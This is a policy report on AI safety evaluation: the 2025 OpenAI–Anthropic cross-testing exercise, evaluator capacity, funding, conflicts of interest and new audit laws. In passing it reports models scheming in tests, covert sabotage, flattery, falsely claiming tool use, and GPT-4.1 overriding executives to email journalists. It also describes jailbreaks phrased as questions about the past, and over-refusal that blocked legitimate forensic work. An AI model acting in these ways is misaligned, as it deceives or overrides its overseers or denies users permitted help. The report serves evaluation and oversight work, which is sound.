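| OpenAI | Factual questions without web search | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 refused far less but made up more |
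| OpenAI | 13 scenarios that tempt a model to scheme, each run 100 times | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least; almost no difference between the companies |

Anthropic found no severe misalignment in its own models or OpenAI's, and judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. Both companies have long since replaced these models, so what the testers learned about testing is now more useful than the results.

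Each company learned less about its own models than one might expect. OpenAI reported that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. Anthropic said it had learned about its models' limitations from OpenAI's results, but named only broad areas, such as robustness and following instructions. The clearest gain for OpenAI was a set of scenarios outside its usual tests. In one test, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When executives tried to undo its changes, it emailed journalists without being told to.

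The exercise revealed faults in the tests. Anthropic's software made models request tools in ordinary text, which suited Claude, instead of through OpenAI's built-in method. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then stopping. In a separate test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this difference to their setup, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps. Someone who saw only the scores would have greatly overestimated how dangerous Claude was compared with OpenAI's models.

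OpenAI had trouble with the automated scorer in its jailbreak test, which used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises. One of the most effective was to ask about the past. For example, o4-mini gave detailed advice when asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors. The Claude models scored lower than o3 and o4-mini on resisting jailbreaks. But when staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from scoring errors. The scorer recognised blunt refusals but often marked it as a failure when a model steered the user towards something lawful.

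Even a fairly accurate scorer can overstate how often jailbreaks succeed. Suppose that 24 of 1,200 attempts succeed, a rate of 2%. If the scorer catches all 24 but also wrongly flags 3% of the 1,176 safe answers, it adds about 35 false failures, and the rate appears to be 4.9%. An employee could read all 59 flagged answers in an afternoon, but a beginner may not know to do so.

Both companies had experienced staff using familiar tools, and still had trouble with models they knew less well. A newcomer that downloads the tools faces the same problem, because their makers did not design them for its model. Before trusting any score, the newcomer should check that its model can use the tools at all.

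The exercise shows that two established labs can usefully swap tests, but it doesn't show that either would do the same with a startup. Each lab had strong tests to offer the other, and smaller developers usually don't. Anthropic also said that such exercises would be only a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise in another developer's models. It preferred to release its test materials openly, which reaches many more developers but leaves them to interpret the results themselves.

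### Who the later proposals include

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued in August 2025 that safety tests between rival labs were becoming more important as AI entered a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a second round of testing, this time under a binding contract. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the original report, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones. Neither would have kept the other's data.

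Accounts differ on whether those talks are over. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described them in September as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, fits the second account better. Either way, no second round has been announced, and the plan did not include a smaller developer.

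In July 2026 Elon Musk suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call about safety every few weeks and review each other's major models before release, according to CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*. Under his proposal, governments would step in if a company ignored serious concerns. In September he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies as participants. Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față* reported that his rivals had not agreed.

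Musk's list contains no startups, but his own company, xAI, is a late entrant with plenty of money and apparently few safety staff. It would probably learn more from its rivals' tests than they would from xAI's. That is a good reason to include xAI if the aim is to make models safer, but it also gives the others reason to suspect they would give more than they got.

The closest thing to a later exercise with a smaller developer is a research project in which participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme worked with researchers at the startup Thinking Machines Lab. They created more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles, and used them to find gaps and contradictions in the written rules for how models should behave. The project tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but none from Thinking Machines. The startup's researchers still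 gained experience designing tests with people from an established lab, which is valuable to a company with few practitioners.

### Borrowing staff or building on a lab's model

A practitioner on loan from a lab could teach a smaller developer's staff by reading transcripts with them every day. No lab appears to have announced such a loan. The lab would lose someone it needs, and the person would have to keep track of which methods were secret. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers is a reason to be cautious about informal arrangements. According to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), the dismissal followed an investigation into details of the company's infrastructure that someone had shared with an outside safety organisation. Hiring someone who has left a lab avoids divided loyalties, though the person's confidentiality duties may still apply.

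Many companies can avoid building most safeguards themselves by using an established lab's model. The lab tests the model before release and fixes many of its weaknesses, so the customer can concentrate on the risks of its own product. Using these models is becoming easier as labs sell through more cloud providers. In October 2026, OpenAI agreed to offer its models through Google Cloud as well as Amazon's and Microsoft's services, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*.

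However, the customer may get less protection than it expects. Bowman and colleagues noted that ChatGPT could have instructions and filters that OpenAI's API lacked. In their tests through the API, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when the developer's instructions encouraged it. A company building on a lab's model should ask which safeguards come with the API, and test the finished product with its own instructions and tools.

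A lab's safeguards can also block legitimate security work. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, closed AI tools blocked some of its forensic work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions. This account comes from the chip maker Nvidia, quoted in The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia was promoting open models at the time, but the problem is believable because examining an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out. A security company that depends on a lab's model should arrange looser limits before an emergency, or keep another model ready.

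The lab can also withdraw its model. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, which had bought the coding tool Cursor, that it planned to stop supplying models for Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It extended the deadline, then agreed in early December to continue under stricter limits on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The case is unusual because SpaceX is a large company and competes directly with OpenAI. But a startup in its position would have had less bargaining power and might have had no other product to sell.

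### Secrets, copying and Chinese developers

A company that lets a rival test its models exposes valuable information. Ehsan argues that a rival with privileged access learns what a model can do, how its safeguards work and where they fail. This puts the tested company at an immediate disadvantage, while everyone shares the safety benefit. Unreleased models are the most sensitive, because a rival could learn what is coming and prepare its own product. But a deal that covers only public models cannot affect the decision to release them.

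Testing also creates a risk of copying, because a tester needs many answers from a model and those answers could help train a competitor. The hypothetical test in the previous section used 1.2 billion tokens, enough text to be worth stealing. A promise not to keep the data helps only if the model's owner trusts the tester. Hindustan Times reports that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year. Trust was limited even between OpenAI and Anthropic. SQ Magazine reported that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over breaches of its terms of service, although the two companies still went ahead with the 2025 exercise.

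When a lab tests a startup's model, it reveals little about its own models, so it has less reason to fear copying. The startup takes the greater risk, because a much larger competitor would see the model's strengths before the startup's customers did. The lab's main objection is likely to be the staff time required, since practitioners assigned to the startup can't work on the lab's own next release. Labs can more easily share filters and testing software, which take up no staff time once released and do little to help a rival build a better product.

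A written warning can also create legal trouble for the developer. Musk said that if a rival has raised a serious concern and the developer releases the model anyway, "the liability in that case would be enormous". But a warning from an outside evaluator would leave the same record, and a developer that avoids all outside tests to prevent this may later have to explain why.

Politics makes it even harder for American labs to help Chinese developers. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the White House science director described distillation as "stealing". The administration was considering sanctions, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If the administration restricted trade with Moonshot, an American lab would need legal advice, and perhaps a licence, before giving it technical help. Even without sanctions,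 few labs would want to justify to Congress helping a company they accuse of copying them.

Transformer argues that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones and tend to release their models' weights. If so, some of the developers whose mistakes would be hardest to undo are among those American labs are least free to help. These developers can still use published methods and open safeguard models, and governments can test their models, as Britain and the US did with Kimi K3.

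### Safety talks and competition law

Companies willing to share still have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Federal guidelines used to describe collaborations that regulators would not normally challenge, but the government withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. Regulators asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

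The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. If a lab shows a startup how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, both companies remain free to release whatever they like. But if they agree to hold back their next models until the spring, customers lose the benefit of competition between them, which antitrust law exists largely to prevent. Such an agreement may be unlawful even if the companies have a good safety reason for it.

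Shared safety standards fall between these cases. A company that helps decide how capable a model must be before it needs extra safeguards can influence when competitors may release their own models. AI Central cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of cooperation that may also limit competition. Members of this consortium look for security flaws in critical infrastructure and have exclusive access to the Mythos Preview model. A startup outside such a group may face larger competitors with better tools for defending their software and more influence over the rules.

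The distinction between methods and pace became a legal question in September 2026, when several AI leaders publicly supported slowing development. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The complaint concerns pace, so a win for the subscribers would not necessarily make joint testing unlawful. Company lawyers may still become more cautious about any meeting between rivals.

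Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Altman is probably right about exchanging tests, which the two companies did in 2025 without a waiver. Amodei has the stronger case if the talks cover slowing AI development. But companies could use an exemption to protect themselves from competition, especially from newcomers. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put a question to antitrust experts. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

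Other proposals would protect specific kinds of cooperation. ICLE, a research centre, suggested in May that regulators use a 25% market-share limit for joint research and development. A large lab might exceed that limit alone, however small its partner. Until the rules are clearer, a smaller developer can lower its risk by limiting discussions with a lab to test methods, results and incidents. It should not discuss prices, product plans or release dates, and it should record that it made its own release decision.

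### A lab or an outside evaluator

For most smaller developers, an outside evaluator is the better partner for testing a model, and an established lab is more useful for advice on safeguards. The table compares the two on the four points that matter most.

| | Established lab | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Training, live filters and real attacks, mostly on its own models | Test design and comparison of several companies' models |
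| Conflict of interest | Competes with the developer, or wants to sell it a model | May depend on large labs for access or income |
| Confidentiality | Could use what it learns in its own products | Holds several companies' secrets, but does not sell a rival model |
| Credibility | Outsiders may suspect a favour to a partner or an attack on a rival | More independent, though critics question some evaluators' ties |

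An evaluator's conflicts of interest are usually less serious when the client is small. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have little power over the AI companies they assess. A startup has no such advantage over METR or Apollo, which can do without its goodwill. When a lab tests a startup, the lab has the power. It may also supply the startup's model, and the startup would find it hard to dispute a bad result from a company that could cut off its access.

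An evaluator's findings can still be useful when the developer pays for the work. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. A smaller developer can put the same condition in its contract with an evaluator and publish it.

A rival lab has a more direct interest in the result of an evaluation than an independent evaluator does, because it may gain customers if the release is late. The labs seem to accept this, since they promised in the White House accord to work with independent evaluators, not to test each other's models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement worry about catastrophic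 risks from AI, so a critic could say that they are inclined to find danger.

A developer can sometimes use a lab's methods without giving the lab access to its model. OpenAI and Apollo Research together designed the scheming tests that OpenAI used in 2025, and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn also helped organise the exercise. An evaluator like Apollo could run a lab's tests on a startup's model and give the results only to the startup. The lab would have to agree, and it might worry that its secret questions would leak.

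In August 2026, Google DeepMind began a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations to test a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a cryptographic "box" (Google DeepMind, 2026). The box keeps the test questions confidential, so developers cannot use them to prepare later models. If the method works for longer tests with tools, a lab could lend its best questions to an evaluator without revealing them to the startup being tested. Someone would still have to check whether the startup's model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test did not suit it.

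## Whether evaluators have the capacity and independence to help

An evaluator can run a lab's questions on a startup's model only if it has staff free to do so. In 2024, evaluators complained mainly that AI companies would not give them access. By autumn 2026, the largest companies were offering access, and evaluators' time had become scarcer than access.

### From too little access to too few people

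In a 2024 online discussion, someone at METR acknowledged that the organization was short of capacity and could not promise thorough tests for every top lab at short notice. But they thought the labs' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for lighter work such as commenting on a planned test or going through a checklist of good practice. METR had no formal agreements with any lab at the time, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. SecureBio was also looking for chances to test models before release.

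The labs were reluctant for reasons besides secrecy. Someone who knew about METR's early work with Anthropic recalled that the hard part was keeping the model running for the testers while Anthropic rebuilt the systems around it. Contacts on both sides also kept changing. A startup that is still building its systems can expect the same problems, and can reduce them by making one engineer responsible for the evaluator's access throughout the test.

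Demand for evaluators rose abruptly in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring them inside their companies and six companies signed the White House accord. CNBC (2026) wrote in October that evaluators had worked in a relatively quiet part of the industry until about two months earlier. If each of the six signatories wanted a team as large as METR's six-person team at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, nine more than METR's named technical staff. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people were enough, told Global Security Mag that the test was whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. If it does, one lab could occupy most of an evaluation organization's staff.

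Few other organisations could do this work instead. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent testing, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Money no longer seems to limit METR, the best known of them. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it is still short of people.

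### Why the strongest models come first

METR describes its purpose as studying the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them, and it plans periodic assessments of the companies at the frontier. A startup whose model trails the best by a year falls outside that purpose, even if it needs help.

METR has more staff and money than before, but it has used them to look more closely at a few large companies. Its published work shows the effect of this choice. METR lists six evaluations done in partnership with a developer in 2025 and two in 2026. It also lists three tests of Chinese open-weight models done without the developers' involvement in 2025, and none in 2026.

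Evaluators have good reasons to focus on the strongest models. A new danger will probably appear in those models first, and what evaluators learn from them helps them test weaker models that later reach the same level. Barnes adds in a fundraising appeal for METR that the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to keep up with frontier research. An evaluator that spent most of its time on weaker models would gradually lose this knowledge.

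However, another test sometimes does more good on a weaker model than on the strongest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several teams have already tested a lab's new model, and one more test has a 2% chance of finding a serious flaw they missed. Nobody outside a startup has tested its weaker, open-weight model, and a first test has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. If the flaw in the startup's model would do a fifth as much harm, testing that model is worth twice as much as testing the lab's (0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04, against 0.02). If it would do only a twentieth as much harm, the reverse is true. The choice therefore depends on how much damage the weaker model could do, which nobody knows well until someone has tested it.

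No major evaluator appears to publish a waiting list or the number of requests it turns down. The time labs allow for testing indirectly shows how hurried the work is. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra in five business days and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then received four, according to its disclosure. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

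An evaluator that must drop other work for a lab at two weeks' notice will struggle to keep a promise to a startup. The startup's best response is to offer three months' notice, 20 full days with the finished model, and freedom to publish, which labs often don't offer. A test on those terms may interest researchers even if the model is unremarkable. The contract should also cover what happens if the evaluator's staff are called away to a larger client.

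If the evaluator still says no, the startup can at least make the refusal public. In the 2024 discussion, METR's representative expected that if a lab had a formal arrangement and METR lacked the staff to run a test, both would want to tell the public that the lab had done its part. A smaller developer could ask for a similar statement, so that customers could distinguish it from companies that had not looked for an evaluator.

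### Donations and free use of models

METR relies on donations from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes a grant of about $17 million to METR, part of roughly $38 million shared with the research organisation RAND. The UK AI Security Institute has also given METR money, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice.

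METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes said in the appeal that METR would consider gifts from individual lab employees, excluding senior decision-makers, if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, so no lab can directly cut its budget.

The labs can still end METR's access to unreleased models and its free use of released ones. That free use is valuable, as the $600,000 run up with METR's stolen key shows. METR has acknowledged in a report that both benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It has also said that, in its assessment of four companies, this led it to let them withdraw silently, leave out some unflattering claims, and set a fairly high bar for contesting what the companies wanted to remove.

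Few evaluators have been as frank about this. The admission also shows how a report can become milder without anyone changing a conclusion. An evaluator may decide that one removal isn't worth an argument, then decide the same about the next nine. Each decision can be reasonable when the evaluator needs to return next year, but together they may leave readers with a more favorable view of the company than the evaluator has.

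A startup has no such hold over METR, but it can't hire METR either, because METR takes no fees.

### Fees from the company under test

A developer can hire an evaluator such as Apollo Research, which generally charges a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation.

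These rules prevent the crudest conflicts, but any paid evaluator still hopes for another contract. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, $4 million from each of two labs and $200,000 from each of ten startups. Losing a lab would cost it 40% of its income and losing a startup only 2%, so it can judge a startup more independently and be blunt about what it finds. For the same reason, it will probably put the lab first if both need its staff in the same week.

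Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves much larger sums. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years.

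Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large firms adopt its models. Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), and had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. If an evaluation went badly, Accenture could lose a testing contract and also put its much wider business with Anthropic at risk. Its consultants would also find Claude harder to sell after a damning report by their own colleagues. NPR found that the press releases did not address this conflict.

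On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. One of their minimum conditions was that an evaluator have no other significant commercial business with the companies. Accenture doesn't appear to meet it. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

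In Accenture's favour, it can expand faster than a nonprofit. Its deal with Anthropic also isn't exclusive, and it will do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year, and half of that would pay for 400 staff at $500,000 each. The whole field probably has only several hundred practitioners, so Accenture could not hire that many without training most of them itself. A startup that hires Faculty should ask who will do the work and which frontier models those people have tested.

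### Commercial testing companies

Commercial evaluators with many customers depend less on any one of them. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. According to Sacra's *Public Benchmarks Enable Private Evaluations*, Vals publishes benchmarks in subjects such as law, tax and finance, and sells private tests on customers' own data. The public results show potential customers how Vals works.

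Most of this business has little to do with catastrophic risk. A bank will pay to learn whether a model reads mortgage applications correctly, because mistakes would cost the bank money. Nobody has the same reason to pay for a test of whether a model helps strangers make weapons, since most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. Such tests can also be expensive to build, as EquiStamp found when it was asked for a serious hacking test.

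In 2025, The Information reported that corporate customers were slow to buy even ordinary evaluation software. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, had about $50 million in annual recurring revenue, of which its testing product, Weave, brought in only 2%, or $1 million, after less than a year on sale. Vals AI's growth suggests that demand may have risen since then, but the slow sales help explain why a young testing company would choose work for banks over tests for biological weapons.

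A commercial evaluator's investors want growth, which usually comes from repeat customers. If those customers advertise their scores, the evaluator has a reason to keep tests that make their models look good. A smaller developer should therefore ask for a fixed test plan before the work starts and agree that the evaluator will keep every result, including those from tests the developer later regrets ordering.

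### Pooled and public money

German boiler inspection offers a model for pooled funding. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, a type of organisation that now certifies cars and medical devices. Because it also insured the boilers, it could lose money if it missed a fault, whereas an AI evaluator normally risks only its reputation.

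Koivula and Tlaie contrast this with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Their warning applies more to Accenture's position than to METR's. Pooled funding would not solve two other problems they point out. Assessors may hold shares in an AI company from an earlier job there, or may hope to work for a company they have assessed.

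A pool could still make testing much cheaper for small companies. Suppose developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.05% of it into a common fund, raising $50 million a year. A company with $20 million in sales would pay $10,000, far less than the price of a single serious test. But if the largest contributors decided which models to test, they could give their own releases priority and choose evaluators they liked. A levy on revenue would also collect almost nothing from a startup that had raised billions but sold little.

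Government funding keeps evaluators from depending on the companies but exposes them to political risk. The American administration, for example, stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A public body can also change its priorities after an election, leaving a developer without help it was counting on.

| Source of money | Examples | Who can withdraw what | Can a smaller developer use it? |
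|---|---|---|---|
| Donations and free model use | METR | Donors can stop giving; labs can end access and free use | Only if the evaluator chooses its model |
| Fees from the tested company | Apollo, Faculty | The client can take its next contract elsewhere, and in Accenture's case other business too | Yes, if it can pay and the evaluator has staff |
| Sales to many customers | Vals AI, EquiStamp | Customers can leave, and investors can refuse more money | Yes, though much of the work measures usefulness |
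| Pooled or public money | AISI, CAISI | Contributors or governments can cut budgets or restrict publication | Depends on who chooses the models |

### Friends, colleagues and former employers

Evaluators and labs also have personal ties. METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. It also disclosed that some people directly involved in one of its projects had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

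METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. When choosing staff for a project, it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. In a field of several hundred practitioners, a strict ban on anyone with past contact would exclude many people who know how to do the work.

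Disclosing conflicts of interest works reasonably well for smaller developers, because few evaluators have friends or former colleagues at an obscure startup. They are more likely to have friends at its competitors, so the startup should ask which members of the team have worked for a rival lab, hold shares in one or live with someone who works at one. It should also ask that those people not see its unreleased model. A large evaluator can usually replace one or two people, but if a specialist team has only three members, the startup may have to accept a conflict of interest or go without the test.

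Outsiders also worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to a Reuters report on CNA. Smaller developers likewise choose their own reviewers when they hire an evaluator. A developer could make the choice more credible by naming two or three acceptable evaluators and letting a major customer or investor pick one.

### What the new laws and promises require

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. Most public measures that followed the 2026 incidents do not impose a mandate.

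California's Senate Bill 813 creates a class of assessors called independent verification organisations. They must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The system is voluntary, so no developer of any size has to hire one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

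The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The registry should help a smaller developer find candidates and avoid some dishonest ones, but it does not itself increase the number of auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy nonprofit, called the framework a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

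*SB 813* (2026), a July legislative summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how the state might have set the standards under a late draft. A seven-member commission would have written a minimum standard for checking whether a system complied with state law, and an advanced one for checking whether it went well beyond that. One seat was reserved for a business with fewer than 100 workers, which would have given small developers a voice. Another was for the head of the state's accountancy board, but none required experience testing frontier models. The final law put a different agency in charge, so other details may also have changed.

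Illinois went further with Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026. The law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Most smaller developers fall below this threshold, but they will have to compete for evaluators with the companies that must be audited.

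How much that matters depends on what the audits involve. If eight companies each needed six auditors for three months a year, they would need the equivalent of 12 full-time people. If each kept six evaluators permanently, as Anthropic does with METR, they would need 48. Periodic audits would leave much more capacity for everyone else than embedding evaluators does, though auditors would also miss more of what happens between visits.

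Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. It also relies on independent verification organisations. Under Fathom's original proposal, the government would license these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom sponsored California's law and helped draft the federal bill. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on labs for income might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep them happy. OpenAI supports this part of the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

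The White House accord commits companies to less. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised to monitor their systems and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force and contains no standard for choosing an evaluator. The signatories are among the richest companies in the world, and the accord's main effect on a startup is to put six more large clients ahead of it in the queue for evaluators.

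| Measure | What it requires | Who is covered | Likely effect on the supply of practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | State standards for verification organisations; developers take part by choice | Assessors, and developers that volunteer | Could improve quality; trains people only if the standards demand it |
| AB 1405, California | A state registry with rules on conduct | AI auditors | Makes auditors easier to find |
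| SB 315, Illinois | Compliance audits from 2028, with public summaries | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Adds steady paid demand |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Would create a national role for verification organisations | AI companies that they test | Depends on the licensing rules |
| White House accord | A promise to work with an outside evaluator | Six large companies | Adds demand at once |

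### Testing by governments

The US government also offers to examine models, under an executive order of 2 June 2026 that called for a voluntary process in which labs submit a model up to 30 days before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House then decided to keep the criteria secret from everyone except companies that might take part. Some smaller companies attended the August meeting where officials went through the draft. Others can't look up whether their model is eligible, so they can't plan a release around the review.

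One earlier plan did include smaller developers. In February 2025, the American institute now called CAISI chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* promised that developers of all sizes could test a model once and choose to share the results with a network of government institutes. The government would help design the tests and Scale would run them, so the government would not need its own testing infrastructure.

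This is close to what a startup needs, although the plan mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, but not weapons or hacking. The partnership's first benchmark, the chemistry test DualChem, appeared about 20 months later. DualChem is more useful for safety, but a developer still needs someone to interpret the score.

AISI has much more experience, but a developer can't simply order a test from it. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 because the weights of a strong model were about to become public, and a modest specialised model would give them less reason to act. Their access also has limits. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it could not verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI had no obligation to wait until it could.

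Unlike the accord, government testing adds experienced people. AISI has given specialists from other professions frontier models to work on, and some will later take that experience to companies or evaluators. A government that wanted to help smaller developers could reserve some of its institute's tests for them, say one in five, and let their staff watch. Neither Britain nor the US appears to have done this.

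### Whether accreditation would produce practitioners

Accreditation could fill the market with auditors who have never tested a frontier model. The July draft of SB 813 defined an AI auditor as any person or organisation that carried out a covered audit for someone else. Its grounds for removing an auditor from the register included false reports, conflicts of interest and poor records. The draft mentioned competence only as something an auditor's conduct might later call into question.

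Someone trained in ordinary compliance could meet most such rules and still miss the important mistakes. In the hypothetical example, a model's success rate at a simulated attack rose from 5% to 20% once a practitioner gave it better tools. A compliance auditor who saw only the 5% result would check that the company had run the test and that the right manager had signed the form. Because the paperwork was correct, the auditor would certify the company even though the test had understated what the model could do.

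Competition on price could make this worse. Suppose a practitioner costs $500,000 a year and a newcomer $200,000. A team of one practitioner and two newcomers costs $900,000, 50% more than a team of three newcomers. A developer without a practitioner of its own can't easily tell the two teams' reports apart, so it may choose the cheaper team. Honest firms would then struggle to recover the cost of experienced staff, even though the registry treated everyone equally.

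Supporters of a paid market reply that people become practitioners by doing the work, and somebody has to pay them while they learn. Donations fund a few dozen people at METR. Mandatory audits would give firms predictable income for years, which would justify hiring juniors who take time to become useful. AISI's rapid growth supports this view.

That argument holds only if the newcomers work with experienced people. If new firms hired 300 staff, with two juniors for each practitioner, they would need 100 practitioners, a fifth of a field of 500. If half the juniors became practitioners after two years, the field would gain another 100. But if the original 100 had already been training two people each in their old jobs, their move would add nobody. The market increases the supply when it leads a lab engineer who supervised no one to start teaching, or when it pays for apprentices an evaluator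 could not otherwise afford.

Both sides are therefore partly right, and the licensing rules will decide which effect is larger. A state could require every assessment to include someone who has tested a frontier model, but this would limit the number of audits while so few people have that experience. It could also test applicants, for example by giving each firm the same model with a dangerous ability that basic prompting does not reveal, and a set of transcripts in which some successes came from cheating. Firms that found neither the ability nor the cheating could still check documents but would not be allowed to judge what a model can do.

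Such an exam would also admit capable people from other professions who had never worked at a lab, and a smaller developer could use the results to choose an evaluator. Someone would have to update it often, because the answers would leak and the models would change. California has time to design one before many companies ask for its certificates. Illinois has 13 months until the first audits under its law become compulsory in January 2028, and even a promising junior may need two years to be ready.
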